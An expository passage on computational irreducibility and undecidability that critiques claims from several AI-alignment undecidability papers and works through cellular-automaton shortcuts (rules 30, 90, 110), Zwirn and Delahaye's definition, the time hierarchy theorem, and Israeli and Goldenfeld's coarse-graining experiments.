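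A program with loops is not guaranteed to halt. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the preprint of the same work, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model might never produce the token that ends its reply, so operators limit the number of tokens. An agent program that calls the model repeatedly needs a separate limit on that outer loop. They suggest a global step counter or a built-in parameter that forces the whole system into a final state.

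The preprint also claims that once we can decide whether such systems halt, we can decide their other properties, including alignment. This is not true in general. For example, a program can take a number n, run T on x for n steps, and print "done" if T has stopped by then and "not yet" otherwise. It halts for every n, but deciding whether it ever prints "done" means deciding whether T halts on x. The claim also requires a limit on the inputs, which Melo and colleagues have in their example with L bits.

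The limit must also be a definite number. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that the finiteness of hardware is not enough to avoid undecidability. It relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, under which no procedure can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. Each structure is finite, but their sizes have no upper limit, so a procedure that checks them one by one may never finish.

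### Counting the inputs

A deployed language model accepts a maximum number of tokens, and its operators can cap the length of its replies. With both limits in place, anyone who has the weights can in principle decide whether some prompt leads to a given output by trying every prompt. If the program around the network picks tokens at random, the random numbers count as part of the input. The question is therefore decidable, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all in practice.

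Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a computer can test 10,000 prompts a second. It would need about three days for all prompts of two tokens, and about 400 years for all prompts of three tokens. The number of prompts with 1,000 tokens is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each were a computer that had tested 10¹⁸ prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10¹¹⁶ prompts.

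A similar calculation applies to finite computers. A machine with M bits of memory, including everything that determines its next step, has 2ᴹ possible states. If it runs for 2ᴹ steps without input and does not halt, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. Checking for this takes only about twice the machine's memory, because a counter that goes up to 2ᴹ takes about M bits, although Melo and colleagues write that it would take a much larger computer. The obstacle is time. A machine with one megabit of memory has 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states, whereas Melo and colleagues suggest that designers should aim for a limit more like 2⁸⁰ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish 2⁸⁰ steps in two weeks.

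A huge number of inputs does not by itself make a program hard to verify. There are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ pairs of 1,000-digit numbers, but an engineer can prove that an adding circuit is correct for all of them by reasoning about one digit and the carry. Whether a similar proof exists for a trained network depends on the network and on what we want to prove. Even if one exists, finding it may take a lot of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that checking alignment over all inputs is computationally hard in the worst case, even for feed-forward networks.

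### Undecidable and irreducible

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, go further and infer irreducibility from undecidability. They assume that any artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, must be computationally universal. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently expressive formal system contains true statements that it cannot prove. When an AI meets such statements, they argue, it has to fall back on heuristics or outside data, which may make its behaviour unpredictable. But using a heuristic doesn't necessarily make a system unpredictable. If a program searches for a proof for a million steps and then answers "no", anyone who knows that rule can predict what it will do if the search fails.

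Their proof concerns whether an agent's outputs stabilize as it adapts. They construct an agent that simulates T on x and gives stable outputs if and only if T halts, so no procedure can decide, for every agent, whether its outputs will stabilize. The argument is sound for a class of agents that includes the constructed ones. They then extend the conclusion to "any LLM AI agent", which does not follow. For example, an agent that always answers "yes" has stable outputs, and we can know this without solving the halting problem.

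Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude from the same proof that AI behaviour is ultimately unpredictable, irreducible and impossible to steer. They call behaviour irreducible if people cannot reduce it to understandable principles in order to control it. Wolfram's definition is about how much work it takes to find a later state, so even a successful proof of their claim would not establish irreducibility in his sense. The published version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), puts more emphasis on the condition that models become general enough to approach AGI, but still derives irreducibility from undecidability.

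Both versions recommend a mixture of competing, partly misaligned agents so that no single one dominates. To test this idea, the researchers ran ten ethical debates between language models, with some participants assigned to provoke the others. Commercial models seldom changed their positions, while open models changed theirs more often. The experiment may show how easily models influence each other, but it does not test the theorem. If anything, the stability of the commercial models, which the researchers attribute to guardrails, suggests that developers can steer models to some extent.

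*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) contains a simpler version of the same confusion. It treats the halting problem as an illustration that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". But a computer can use the shortcut for rule 254 to predict any row without running the rule. The paper adds that the important limit is on knowing whether a search will ever end, which is closer to what Turing proved.

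A question about a process can be decidable even when there is no shortcut to the answer. The colour of rule 30's central cell in any given row is decidable, because we can compute every row up to that one, but nobody knows a method that takes substantially less computation.

A process can also have an enormous shortcut and still raise an undecidable question. For example, a machine could perform step k of T at time 2ᵏ and wait between steps. We can find its state at time one million by running only 19 steps of T, since 2²⁰ is more than a million. But the machine stops if and only if T does, so no procedure can decide for every T whether the machine will ever stop.

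For one trained model with fixed limits on its input and running time, undecidability therefore gives no reason to think that its behaviour is unpredictable. The theorems rule out a universal checker, so any guarantee has to rely on specific facts about the model or the system around it. If an agent has no fixed limits on its memory or running time, some questions about its behaviour over all inputs may be undecidable. Even then, less detailed questions may be answerable, just as some cellular automata with undecidable long-term behaviour become predictable at a coarser level. Anyone who wants to know the reply to a particular prompt can run the model, and the halting problem has no bearing on whether some other method would take less computation.

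## Theorems on computations that cannot be shortened

To prove that a process has no shortcut, we have to rule out every program that might provide one, including programs nobody has thought of, whereas a single working method is enough to prove that a shortcut exists. Complexity theorists, who study how much work problems require, can prove that some computations have no shortcut, but they have not proved it for rule 30 or the other automata that people usually offer as examples of irreducibility.

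### Rule 90 in six jumps

Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Its own colour makes no difference. One black cell grows like this:

```
row 0    0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
row 1    0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0
row 2    0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0
row 3    0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0
row 4    1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

In row 2 the single black cell has become two, each two places from the start. Row 4 also has two, each four places from the start. One step copies every black cell one place to the left and one place to the right. Two steps put copies two places to the left and right, and two more back at the start, which cancel because a cell with two black neighbours turns white. Copies cancel in the same way when we combine two double steps, so running the rule for 4, 8, 16 or any other power of two steps has the same effect as one step that copies every black cell that many places to the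 left and right.

Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, a thousand steps amount to six jumps. Each jump splits every black cell in two, so row 1,000 has 64 black cells, at the offsets ±512 ± 256 ± 128 ± 64 ± 32 ± 8. The cell at offset −920 is black, because −512 − 256 − 128 − 64 + 32 + 8 = −920. All these sums are multiples of 8, so the cell at −918 is white.

The shortcut is simpler to state in binary. The cell at offset j after t steps is black exactly when (t + j)/2 is a whole number and t has a 1 everywhere that number has a 1. For offsets −920 and −918 the numbers are 40 and 41:

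```
1000    1111101000
  40    0000101000
  41    0000101001
```

The last binary digit of 41 is 1, while that of 1,000 is 0. This test takes ten digit comparisons, while growing the whole pattern takes 3 + 5 + … + 2,001 = 1,002,000 cell updates. Updating only the cells that can affect offset −920 still takes about 39,000 updates.

### The search for a shortcut to rule 30

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column under rule 30's first black cell. He asked whether the column ever settles into a repeating cycle, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes work at least proportional to n. The questions seem to remain open. MathWorld lists them without mentioning an award, and *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) presents new ways of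 writing rule 30's pattern but states that they answer none of the three.

Answers to these questions would not necessarily settle whether rule 30 is irreducible. A column can go on forever without repeating and still be easy to predict. Under rule 90, for example, the column just to the right of the starting cell is black at steps 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each one less than a power of two. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) points out that running rule 30 for n steps takes on the order of n² updates. Even if someone proved that finding the nth cell takes at least n operations, there could still be a method that finds the millionth cell in a million operations instead of a trillion.

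Mathematicians have proved some partial results about rule 30. Jen showed that at most one column of a pattern with a finite starting configuration can eventually repeat. According to *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026), it is not known whether such a column exists. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, showed that the cells at any fixed distance from the pattern's right edge repeat with a period that is a power of two. For instance, the second cell from the edge is black in every odd row, and the fourth cycles through black, black, white, white, so we can tell that both are white in row one million without running the rule. This does not help with the central column, because the centre gets one cell further from the edge at every step, so each new central cell belongs to a different cycle.

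*Diagonal Periods* also rules out one narrow kind of shortcut for rule 30. Rule 90's digit test needs almost no memory, since a machine that reads the digits in order only has to remember whether the test has failed yet. Using the first 131,072 cells of rule 30's central column, the paper shows that any machine that reads the binary digits of n from the right and then gives the colour of the nth cell, with a fixed number of internal states, needs at least 8,191 states. The result does not rule out machines with 8,191 or more states, or programs that use growing memory.

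We can't tell from the rule table whether a shortcut exists. Rule 22 differs from rule 30 in only one of its eight entries: three cells coloured white, black, black give white under rule 22 and black under rule 30. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves a formula for the pattern that rule 22 grows from one black cell. Row m of this pattern has 2ᵏ black cells if m is even and 3 × 2ᵏ if m is odd, where k is the number of 1s when m/2, rounded down, is written in binary. Row 1,001 therefore has 3 × 2⁶ = 192 black cells.

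### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

Even when nobody knows a shortcut for a computation, proving it irreducible requires a precise definition of irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) tried to turn Wolfram's idea into such a definition in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*.

A single result is never irreducible, because the fastest program for it just prints the stored answer. Someone who has looked up rule 30's millionth central cell, for example, can write a program that just prints "1" or "0". Irreducibility therefore has to be about programs that compute the nth result correctly for every n.

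"Substantially less work" has to mean a saving of more than a constant factor, because for any Turing machine program, a designer can build a machine with a larger alphabet that does several of the old steps at once. The number of steps also depends on the type of machine. Checking whether a word of length n is a palindrome takes on the order of n² steps on a Turing machine with one tape, but only about n on one with two. Simulating an elementary automaton for n steps takes on the order of n³ steps with one tape and n² with two.

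With these conventions, Zwirn and Delahaye sort the elementary automata by comparing the work needed to run them with that needed to find row n directly. Their printed table lists rule 90 twice, once where rule 30 seems to belong, so the table here is derived from the rules themselves. It gives orders of magnitude for patterns that start from one black cell.

| Rule | What happens to the black cell | Running n steps | Writing row n directly |
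|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | It stays where it is | n | constant |
| 2 | It moves one place left per step | n | n |
| 90 and 254 | It grows into a regular pattern | n² | n |
| 30 and 110 | It grows into an irregular pattern | n² | unknown |

Only rules in the last line could be irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye consider several definitions that might identify such rules, and reject three kinds.

One proposed definition of irreducibility uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Under this definition, an automaton is irreducible if its rows are more complex than their row numbers. But rule 254, whose rows are solid black blocks, can also pass this test. Algorithmic complexity is of little help in any case because it ignores running time. "Run rule 30 for a million steps" is a short description of a row that may take a trillion cell updates to produce.

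Zwirn and Delahaye reject logical depth, although it looks more promising because it measures how long the shortest program takes to run. Their objection is that the shortest program can differ from row to row, whereas a shortcut has to be a single program that works for every row. Logical depth also fails for yes-or-no questions, because the shortest program that outputs "yes" is always quick, however hard it was to find the answer.

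They also consider a definition based only on speed, under which an automaton is irreducible if no program can compute row n in fewer steps than running the automaton. They think this definition leaves out the idea that computing row n requires following roughly the same path as the automaton. For prediction, though, speed seems to be enough, since a slow method is no more useful if it follows a different path.

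Under their final definition, an automaton is irreducible if *every* program that computes row n for every n meets the following condition. While the program works on row n, data must appear in its memory, in order, from which one fixed converter can quickly produce row 1, row 2 and so on up to row n − 1. If the best step-by-step simulation takes T(n) steps to reach row n, it averages T(n)/n steps per row, and the converter must need far fewer steps than that for each row.

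From this definition they prove that no program can beat simulation by more than a constant factor:

1. Take any program that computes all the rows of an irreducible automaton.
2. Whenever a stand-in for an earlier row appears, pause the program, have the converter write out the actual row, and then let the program continue.
3. The combined program now lists every row in order, so it is a simulation, and it cannot be faster than the best simulation.
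4. The converter added very little time, so the original program cannot have been much faster either.

For example, suppose the best simulation takes a million steps to reach row 1,000, or 1,000 steps per row. If the converter takes 10 steps per row, it adds only 10,000 steps, or 1%.

The theorem is sound, but the definition already contains most of its conclusion. Applying the theorem requires first showing that every program passes through the stand-ins, which is at least as hard as showing that no program is faster. Zwirn and Delahaye do not prove that requirement for any explicit process, and list it as an open problem.

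*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) changed the definition after Serge Grigorieff found a counterexample. The converter is now allowed about as much time as the fastest program takes per row on average. With less time, it could not read a stand-in and write out a full row of a growing automaton. The paper also separates functions that are irreducible for every n from those that are irreducible only for infinitely many n. A function that gives 1 for every even n and something irreducible for every odd n is of the second kind.

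### Testing the candidates

Zwirn and Delahaye name six candidates for irreducibility: 2ⁿ written in base 10, n!, the nth prime number, the logistic map (a formula people often use to illustrate chaos), rule 30 and rule 110. They do not test these candidates. A rough calculation suggests that 2ⁿ is not irreducible.

Writing out every power of two up to 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ in decimal takes about 150 billion digits. Repeated squaring avoids writing nearly all of these digits. It gets 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ by squaring 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, gets that by squaring 2²⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and so on, with an extra doubling whenever the exponent is odd. With the multiplication method taught in schools, the 19 squarings need about 30 billion single-digit multiplications. That saves roughly a factor of five, but constant factors do not count. Faster methods multiply two long numbers in time not much more than proportional to their length. With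 one of these, the advantage of repeated squaring keeps growing with n, so by Zwirn and Delahaye's own theorem 2ⁿ cannot be irreducible. The apparent difficulty came from using decimal, since in binary 2ⁿ is a 1 followed by n zeros.

The same trick works for n!. A program can multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the products in pairs, without computing most of the smaller factorials. The logistic map also fails if its "limited number of digits" means each value is rounded, because there are then only finitely many possible values, so the sequence must eventually repeat.

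The 2013 paper no longer lists 2ⁿ as a candidate. Zwirn uses 3ⁿ there as an example of a function that can be computed from only some of its earlier values, and accepts that a program can do the multiplications in n! in any order. One of his new candidates counts how many of the first n words in a list belong to a given set. He thinks that in general the only way to do this is to test each word.

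That is true of some sets at most. The prime numbers written in binary are also a set of words, and people can count them without testing each number. Of the numbers from 1 to 100, 50 are multiples of 2, 33 of 3, 20 of 5 and 14 of 7. Subtracting all of these counts removes some numbers more than once, so we add back the 45 multiples of two of these primes (16 of 6, 10 of 10, 7 of 14, 6 of 15, 4 of 21 and 2 of 35) and then subtract the 6 multiples of three. That leaves 100 − 117 + 45 − 6 = 22 numbers. These include 1, which is not prime, and leave out 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are, so there are 22 − 1 + 4 = 25 primes up to 100. Refined versions of this method count the primes up to n with much less work than testing each number, and people can use them to find the nth prime without listing the earlier ones. So the nth prime was not a good candidate either.

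Zwirn's other new candidate is the number of Game of Life starting patterns, out of the first n in a list, that are still alive after n steps. Nobody seems to have found a shortcut for this, or for rules 30 and 110. But after four failures out of six, the claim that "there seems to be no other way" is not strong evidence that no shortcut exists.

### Computations that provably take long

Theorists can prove that some problems need a lot of work, though they usually have to construct the problem for the purpose. The main tool is the time hierarchy theorem, which adds a clock to the argument that Turing used for the halting problem. Consider a program D that takes the text of another program p:

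```
D(p):
    let n be the length of p
    run p on its own text for n² steps
    if p has answered "yes":
        answer "no"
    else:
        answer "yes"
```

Suppose some program q always gives the same answers as D within n² steps. When D receives q's text, it runs q to the end, because q finishes in time, and then answers the opposite. So q and D disagree about this input, and no such q exists. The full proof lets D run its input program slightly longer and pads that program's text with useless symbols, so that it also covers programs that take 10n² or 1,000n² steps.

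D always stops, so all its answers are decidable. It needs a little more than n² steps because it has to keep track of the program it is running. Zwirn and Delahaye cite the general form of the theorem, under which some functions are computable in n² log² n steps but not in n². So a kind of irreducibility certainly exists, but this is worst-case hardness. Any faster program must get some inputs wrong, but those inputs might be very rare or of no interest to anyone.

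Zwirn and Delahaye use the hierarchy theorem to limit how much anyone can speed up a universal machine. A good universal machine takes about log n times as long as the n-step program it imitates. If it could be made much faster on every program, all programs could be sped up, including those for which the theorem rules this out. The greatest possible speed-up is therefore a factor of about log² n, which is around 400 for a million steps, ignoring constants.

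This makes precise Wolfram's argument about outrunning a universal system. Like that argument, the limit applies only to methods that speed up *all* programs. A network that runs on a universal computer can still have shortcuts, as rule 90 does.

Zwirn mentions a theorem by Blum that some decision problems have an endless series of programs, each much faster than the last, so any method for solving them has a shortcut. Theorists constructed these problems artificially too, and Zwirn reports a widespread belief that no natural problem behaves this way.

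Rule 110 best connects these theorems to the simple automata, because Cook proved that it is universal. As of 2011, Zwirn and Delahaye knew of no simpler universal rule. But a universal system can simulate other machines so slowly that even a huge speed-up would not contradict the theorems. The theorems therefore limit how much rule 110 can be sped up only to the extent that it simulates other machines efficiently.

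If an automaton imitates every other machine efficiently enough, predicting it for n steps is P-complete. This means that we can easily translate any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) into this prediction problem. A method that used many processors in parallel to predict the automaton very quickly would therefore solve all those problems very quickly too. Most theorists doubt that this is possible, but no one has proved that it isn't. P-completeness matters for neural networks because it is a limit on parallel computation, and their layers do most of their work in parallel. It does not rule out an ordinary sequential program that takes n¹·⁵ steps instead of n².

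### Why explicit cases stay unproved

Suppose we give rule 30 an arbitrary starting row of n cells and ask for the colour of one cell after n steps. Running the rule takes on the order of n² updates, and a circuit can do each update with a few logic gates. To show that no substantial shortcut exists, someone would have to prove that every circuit that answers this question needs close to n² gates.

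Nobody has come close to proving such a thing for a comparable problem. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the known lower bounds for general circuits had all been linear, meaning that they grow only in proportion to n, which is hardly more than the work of reading the input. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes meta-complexity, a field that studies why it is so hard to prove that problems are hard.

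Hard functions are extremely common. A function that turns 20 binary digits into a yes or a no has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Each gate in a circuit is one of 16 types and takes its inputs from two places, so circuits with 10,000 gates can compute at most about 2^306,000 different functions. Nearly all functions of 20 digits therefore need more than 10,000 gates. Wolfram could be right that irreducible processes are everywhere, even if mathematicians cannot prove that any of the processes he drew is irreducible.

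On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a long paper, written by one of its models, on how fast computers can multiply matrices (square grids of numbers). Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that it also contains a bound for checking whether a list of n items has any duplicates. If the proof is right, a general circuit needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates to do this, for some positive constant a. Fakti reports that independent specialists have yet to confirm the result. Even with a = 1, the bound for a list of a million items would be about 20 million gates, far below the trillion that n² would give. In Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Williams compares the earlier state of such research to a black hole.

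The same paper mainly claims that matrix multiplication needs about n²·²⁵ operations. The textbook method takes about n³, and n² is the obvious minimum because the answer has n² entries. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* also reports a claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the best exponent is 2. At least one of these claims is wrong, unless they apply to different kinds of arithmetic.

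On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of another long-sought limit, which concerns the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a grid of 20 by 20 numbers, each is a sum of 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) products, and the only difference is that the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The minus signs let products cancel so that a few thousand operations are enough to compute the determinant. Nobody knows an efficient general method for the permanent, and the new proofs imply that none exists in the usual model of arithmetic. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three separate programs have checked Anthropic's proof, though there is no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

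Other recent claims suggest that some computations can be shortened more than experts thought. The exponential time hypothesis holds that for some problems a computer can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their models had disproved it. For *Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard interviewed Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, and the two computer scientists who first proposed it. All three are helping to organize an independent review. Root.cz also describes a claimed improvement on the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting signals into frequencies that had stood for more than 60 years. If these claims hold up, they show that experts can search for a shortcut for decades and miss it. That would weaken Wolfram's case for widespread irreducibility, which rests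 largely on the lack of known shortcuts.

### A shortcut that only one person has

Some computations have shortcuts that only people who know a secret can use. Suppose Alice picks the primes 11 and 23, multiplies them to get 253, and publishes 253 but not the primes. She then asks others to start with 2 and square repeatedly, 1,000 times in all, keeping only the remainder on division by 253 after each squaring. The sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so sharing the work among many computers doesn't help.

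Alice can skip almost all of it. After 1,000 squarings the number is 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰. By a theorem of Euler's, 2²²⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 253, where 220 is (11 − 1) × (23 − 1), so she can repeatedly subtract 220 from the exponent without changing the remainder. Dividing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by 220 leaves 56, which she finds quickly by repeated squaring, so she needs only the remainder of 2⁵⁶. Since 2⁸ = 256 leaves 3, 2⁵⁶ leaves the same remainder as 3⁷ = 2,187, and that remainder is 163.

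Anyone can factor 253, so this lock is useless in practice. With primes hundreds of digits long, it could keep a message locked for a chosen time if, as is assumed but not proved, other people can't find the primes or skip the squarings another way. If Alice asked for a trillion squarings, she would need about 40 to reduce the exponent, then a fixed amount of further work.

This process is not irreducible by Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, because a faster program exists with the primes built into it. The program's existence is enough to rule out irreducibility, even if no one could find it. The task may still take everyone except Alice as long as an irreducible one would. Practical unpredictability therefore does not require irreducibility, and like Humphreys's opacity, it can differ from one person to another.

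### Whether understanding is prediction

Zwirn and Delahaye end by claiming that if the process that leads from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, there could be no way to understand consciousness. They reason that understanding a phenomenon means being able to predict its final state from the initial conditions, or at least to anticipate intuitively what will happen. This would justify the last premise of the argument from irreducibility to opacity, that nobody can understand something that no one is able to predict.

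The program D from the time hierarchy theorem is a counterexample, because theorists understand it completely even though no program can give all of its answers substantially faster. They designed D to give the opposite answer to whatever program it receives, so anyone who has followed the proof knows how it works and why it gives each answer. D is one of the few computations for which theorists have proved such a limit on speed.

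People can also be sure of a result without understanding it. Someone with a tide table can predict high water for the whole year without knowing anything about the moon. In November 2026, a committee of five physicists accepted a proof by an OpenAI model that the equations of Yang-Mills theory, which describe three of the four fundamental forces, are mathematically consistent. The committee had checked that about a million lines of computer-verified code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version of the proof in ordinary language.

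Zwirn's 2013 paper describes understanding differently, as having a mental model of a process that we can use to simulate it. But we can still simulate an irreducible process. A person who works out four rows of rule 30 on squared paper has a good model of the rule. She could not get to row one million in her head, but a person can understand long division very well without being able to do one with a million digits in her head.

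Zwirn could reply that she doesn't understand rule 30's *global* behaviour, since she has no idea what row one million looks like until she computes it. That is a real gap in her knowledge, but it need not extend to everything about the row. She may know the cells near its right edge, and Zwirn himself mentions that Israeli and Goldenfeld found predictable large-scale features in automata that seem irreducible.

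His view is most plausible for exact states. The only explanation of why a certain cell in row one million is black may be the whole calculation. But a result that is slow to find can still have a short explanation. Before Alice reveals her primes, other people have to do all 1,000 squarings to learn that the answer is 163. Once she reveals them, anyone can see why in a few lines.

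## Experiments on predicting cellular automata

Even if nobody can predict every cell of an automaton without running it, some of its large-scale features may be predictable. Engineers, for example, design boilers using pressure and temperature, without tracking individual water molecules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) tested whether automata that seem irreducible have such predictable features. They used coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that keeps only some large-scale information. They gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

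### Blocks and projections

Israeli and Goldenfeld divide the row of cells into blocks of N and use a table, called a projection, to turn each block into a single coarse cell. At least two different blocks must get the same colour, so some detail is lost. One step of the coarse automaton represents N steps of the original. In those N steps, only a block itself and the blocks on either side can affect its state, so the coarse automaton also needs only a cell and its two neighbours to update that cell.

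A projection P is valid if running the original rule for N steps and then projecting always gives the same result as projecting first and then running the coarse rule for one step. Let F(x, y, z) be what the middle one of three blocks becomes after N steps, and let g be the coarse rule. The condition is

P(F(x, y, z)) = g(P(x), P(y), P(z)) for all blocks x, y and z.

Testing P does not require knowing g beforehand. If two triples of blocks have the same projection but lead to different colours, P fails. Otherwise, the results give the table for g.

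With two colours there are 2³ᴺ triples to check, or 64 for N = 2. This finite check is enough to show that an exact projection works for all starting rows and any number of steps, because the same rule applies at every position and every step. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) object in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* that we cannot know whether such predictions will always keep working, but their objection does not apply to exact projections.

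### Rule 128 in pairs

Under rule 128 a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. After two steps, the middle pair of six cells therefore looks like this:

| Six cells | Middle pair after two steps |
|---|---|
| 11 11 11 | 11 |
| 11 11 10 | 10 |
| 01 11 11 | 01 |
| anything else | 00 |

Israeli and Goldenfeld project the pair 11 to black and the other three pairs to white. The new coarse cell is then black only if all six cells were black, which means all three coarse cells were black. The coarse rule is therefore rule 128 again.

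A different projection might make a pair black if it contains *any* black cell. Then 11 11 11 and 10 11 11 both become three black coarse cells. But the first leads to 11, which is black, and the second to 00, which is white, so this projection fails.

Because rule 128 reduces to itself, we can repeat the process with blocks of 4, 8, 16 and so on, and jump as far ahead as we like. Rule 90 also reduces to itself if a pair counts as black when exactly one of its cells is black. This works because of the same cancellation that let us reach row 1,000 in six jumps.

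The gain is much smaller when the coarse rule has no shortcut of its own. One coarse update replaces the updates of N cells over N steps, so coarse-graining cuts the work by a factor of N², however far ahead we predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore call an automaton predictable only if it or one of its coarse versions is reducible.

### Two informative reductions

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells, so long black runs lose one cell at each end per step and new ones never form. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of three, count a block as black only if all three cells are black, and get rule 128.

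This gives a shortcut for one kind of question. If the longest black run in the first row has 101 cells, no three adjacent cells will be black at step 50 or later. Israeli and Goldenfeld also changed a small segment of the first row, and the differences spread without limit through the detailed pattern while the coarse one stayed the same. So an automaton can be very sensitive to small changes and still have features that are easy to predict.

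However, the coarse picture soon goes blank. The longest black run in a random row of 10,000 cells usually has about 13 cells, so after about six steps every coarse cell is white, while rule 146 still produces an irregular pattern at the level of individual cells.

Rule 184 does better. It is a simple model of one-lane traffic, where each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld divide the road into pairs of cells and keep only the number of cars in each pair. Under the coarse rule, one car crosses from a pair into the next in two steps if the first pair has at least one car and the second has at most one. Otherwise no car crosses. For example, if three neighbouring pairs hold 2, 2 and 0 cars, no car can enter the middle pair and one leaves it, so it ends up with 1. We don't need to know the cars' positions within each pair, and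 traffic jams show up as runs of 2s.

### Rule 110 and the count of 240

Israeli and Goldenfeld found reductions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes of behaviour. They mapped which elementary rules reduce to which others using blocks of up to four cells, and no rule on the map reduces to one that appears more complex. The total of 240 also includes reductions with larger blocks and reductions to automata with more than two colours.

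Universal rule 110 is one of the 240. With blocks of five it reduces to rule 0, which turns every cell white. This works because rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010. Only 111, 100 and 000 give a white cell under rule 110, so the middle cell of 01010 would have to come from one of these:

- **111.** The cell to the left must turn black, so its pattern is 011. The next cell to the left then has 001 or 101, which both give black where we need white.
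- **100.** The cell to the right must turn black, so its pattern is 001. The next cell to the right then has 010 or 011, which again both give black.
- **000.** The cell to the left has 000 or 100, which both give white where we need black.

The pattern can therefore appear only in the first row. If we count 01010 as black and every other block of five cells as white, all coarse cells are white after one coarse step and stay white. We then learn only that a block in row one million isn't 01010, which leaves 31 possibilities.

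Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that this reduction is trivial, and they looked for others. Using blocks of 12 cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks because the differences between some blocks never matter later. This saves some work but doesn't make rule 110 predictable. They also reduced Albert and Culik's 14-colour universal automaton to a four-colour one whose cells never change. The coarse version tracks only three kinds of persistent structure. However, the reduction depends on filling the entries that Albert and Culik left blank in their table with "keep the same colour".

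The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because two simple kinds of reduction account for all 240 rules. Any rule that can never produce some pattern reduces to rule 0 once the blocks are long enough, and 226 of the 256 elementary rules are like this. In the other 14, the new cell's color depends only on whether the number of black cells among certain cells of the three-cell neighborhood is odd or even. (There are seven ways to choose the cells, and the new cell can be black for odd or for even.) These rules can be reduced by recording only whether each pair of cells contains an odd number of black cells.

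The experiments show that a universal automaton, rule 110, can have predictable features, but they show this for an irreducible automaton only if rule 110 is irreducible, and nobody has proved that it has no shortcut. The 2004 paper calls rule 110 a proven case of irreducibility, and the 2006 paper treats "irreducible" and "undecidable" as the same thing, "for lack of a better choice". But undecidability doesn't imply irreducibility, since the machine that waits longer and longer between steps raises an undecidable question and still has an enormous shortcut.

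### The sixteen rules that resisted

Israeli and Goldenfeld could not reduce 16 rules: 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the three equivalents of each produced by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. Twelve of these rules produce random-looking patterns, while rule 154 and its equivalents belong to a class with simpler behaviour. *Visualizing computation in large-scale cellular automata* (Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov, 2021) describes the 16 rules as not allowing any computational reduction. This overstates the result, because Israeli and Goldenfeld said they did not know whether the failures came from limited computing power or "something deeper".

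Rule 30 has no reduction to rule 0 because every pattern, whatever the block length, can arise from some earlier row. Changing the left cell of any three always changes the result, so we can construct an earlier row for any pattern by choosing its two rightmost cells freely and then working leftwards, picking each cell to give the required result. The other 15 rules have the same property for either the left or the right cell. These 16 are the only elementary rules for which neither of the two simple kinds of reduction is available, and nobody seems to know whether a more complicated kind exists.

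### Are reductions inevitable at large scales?

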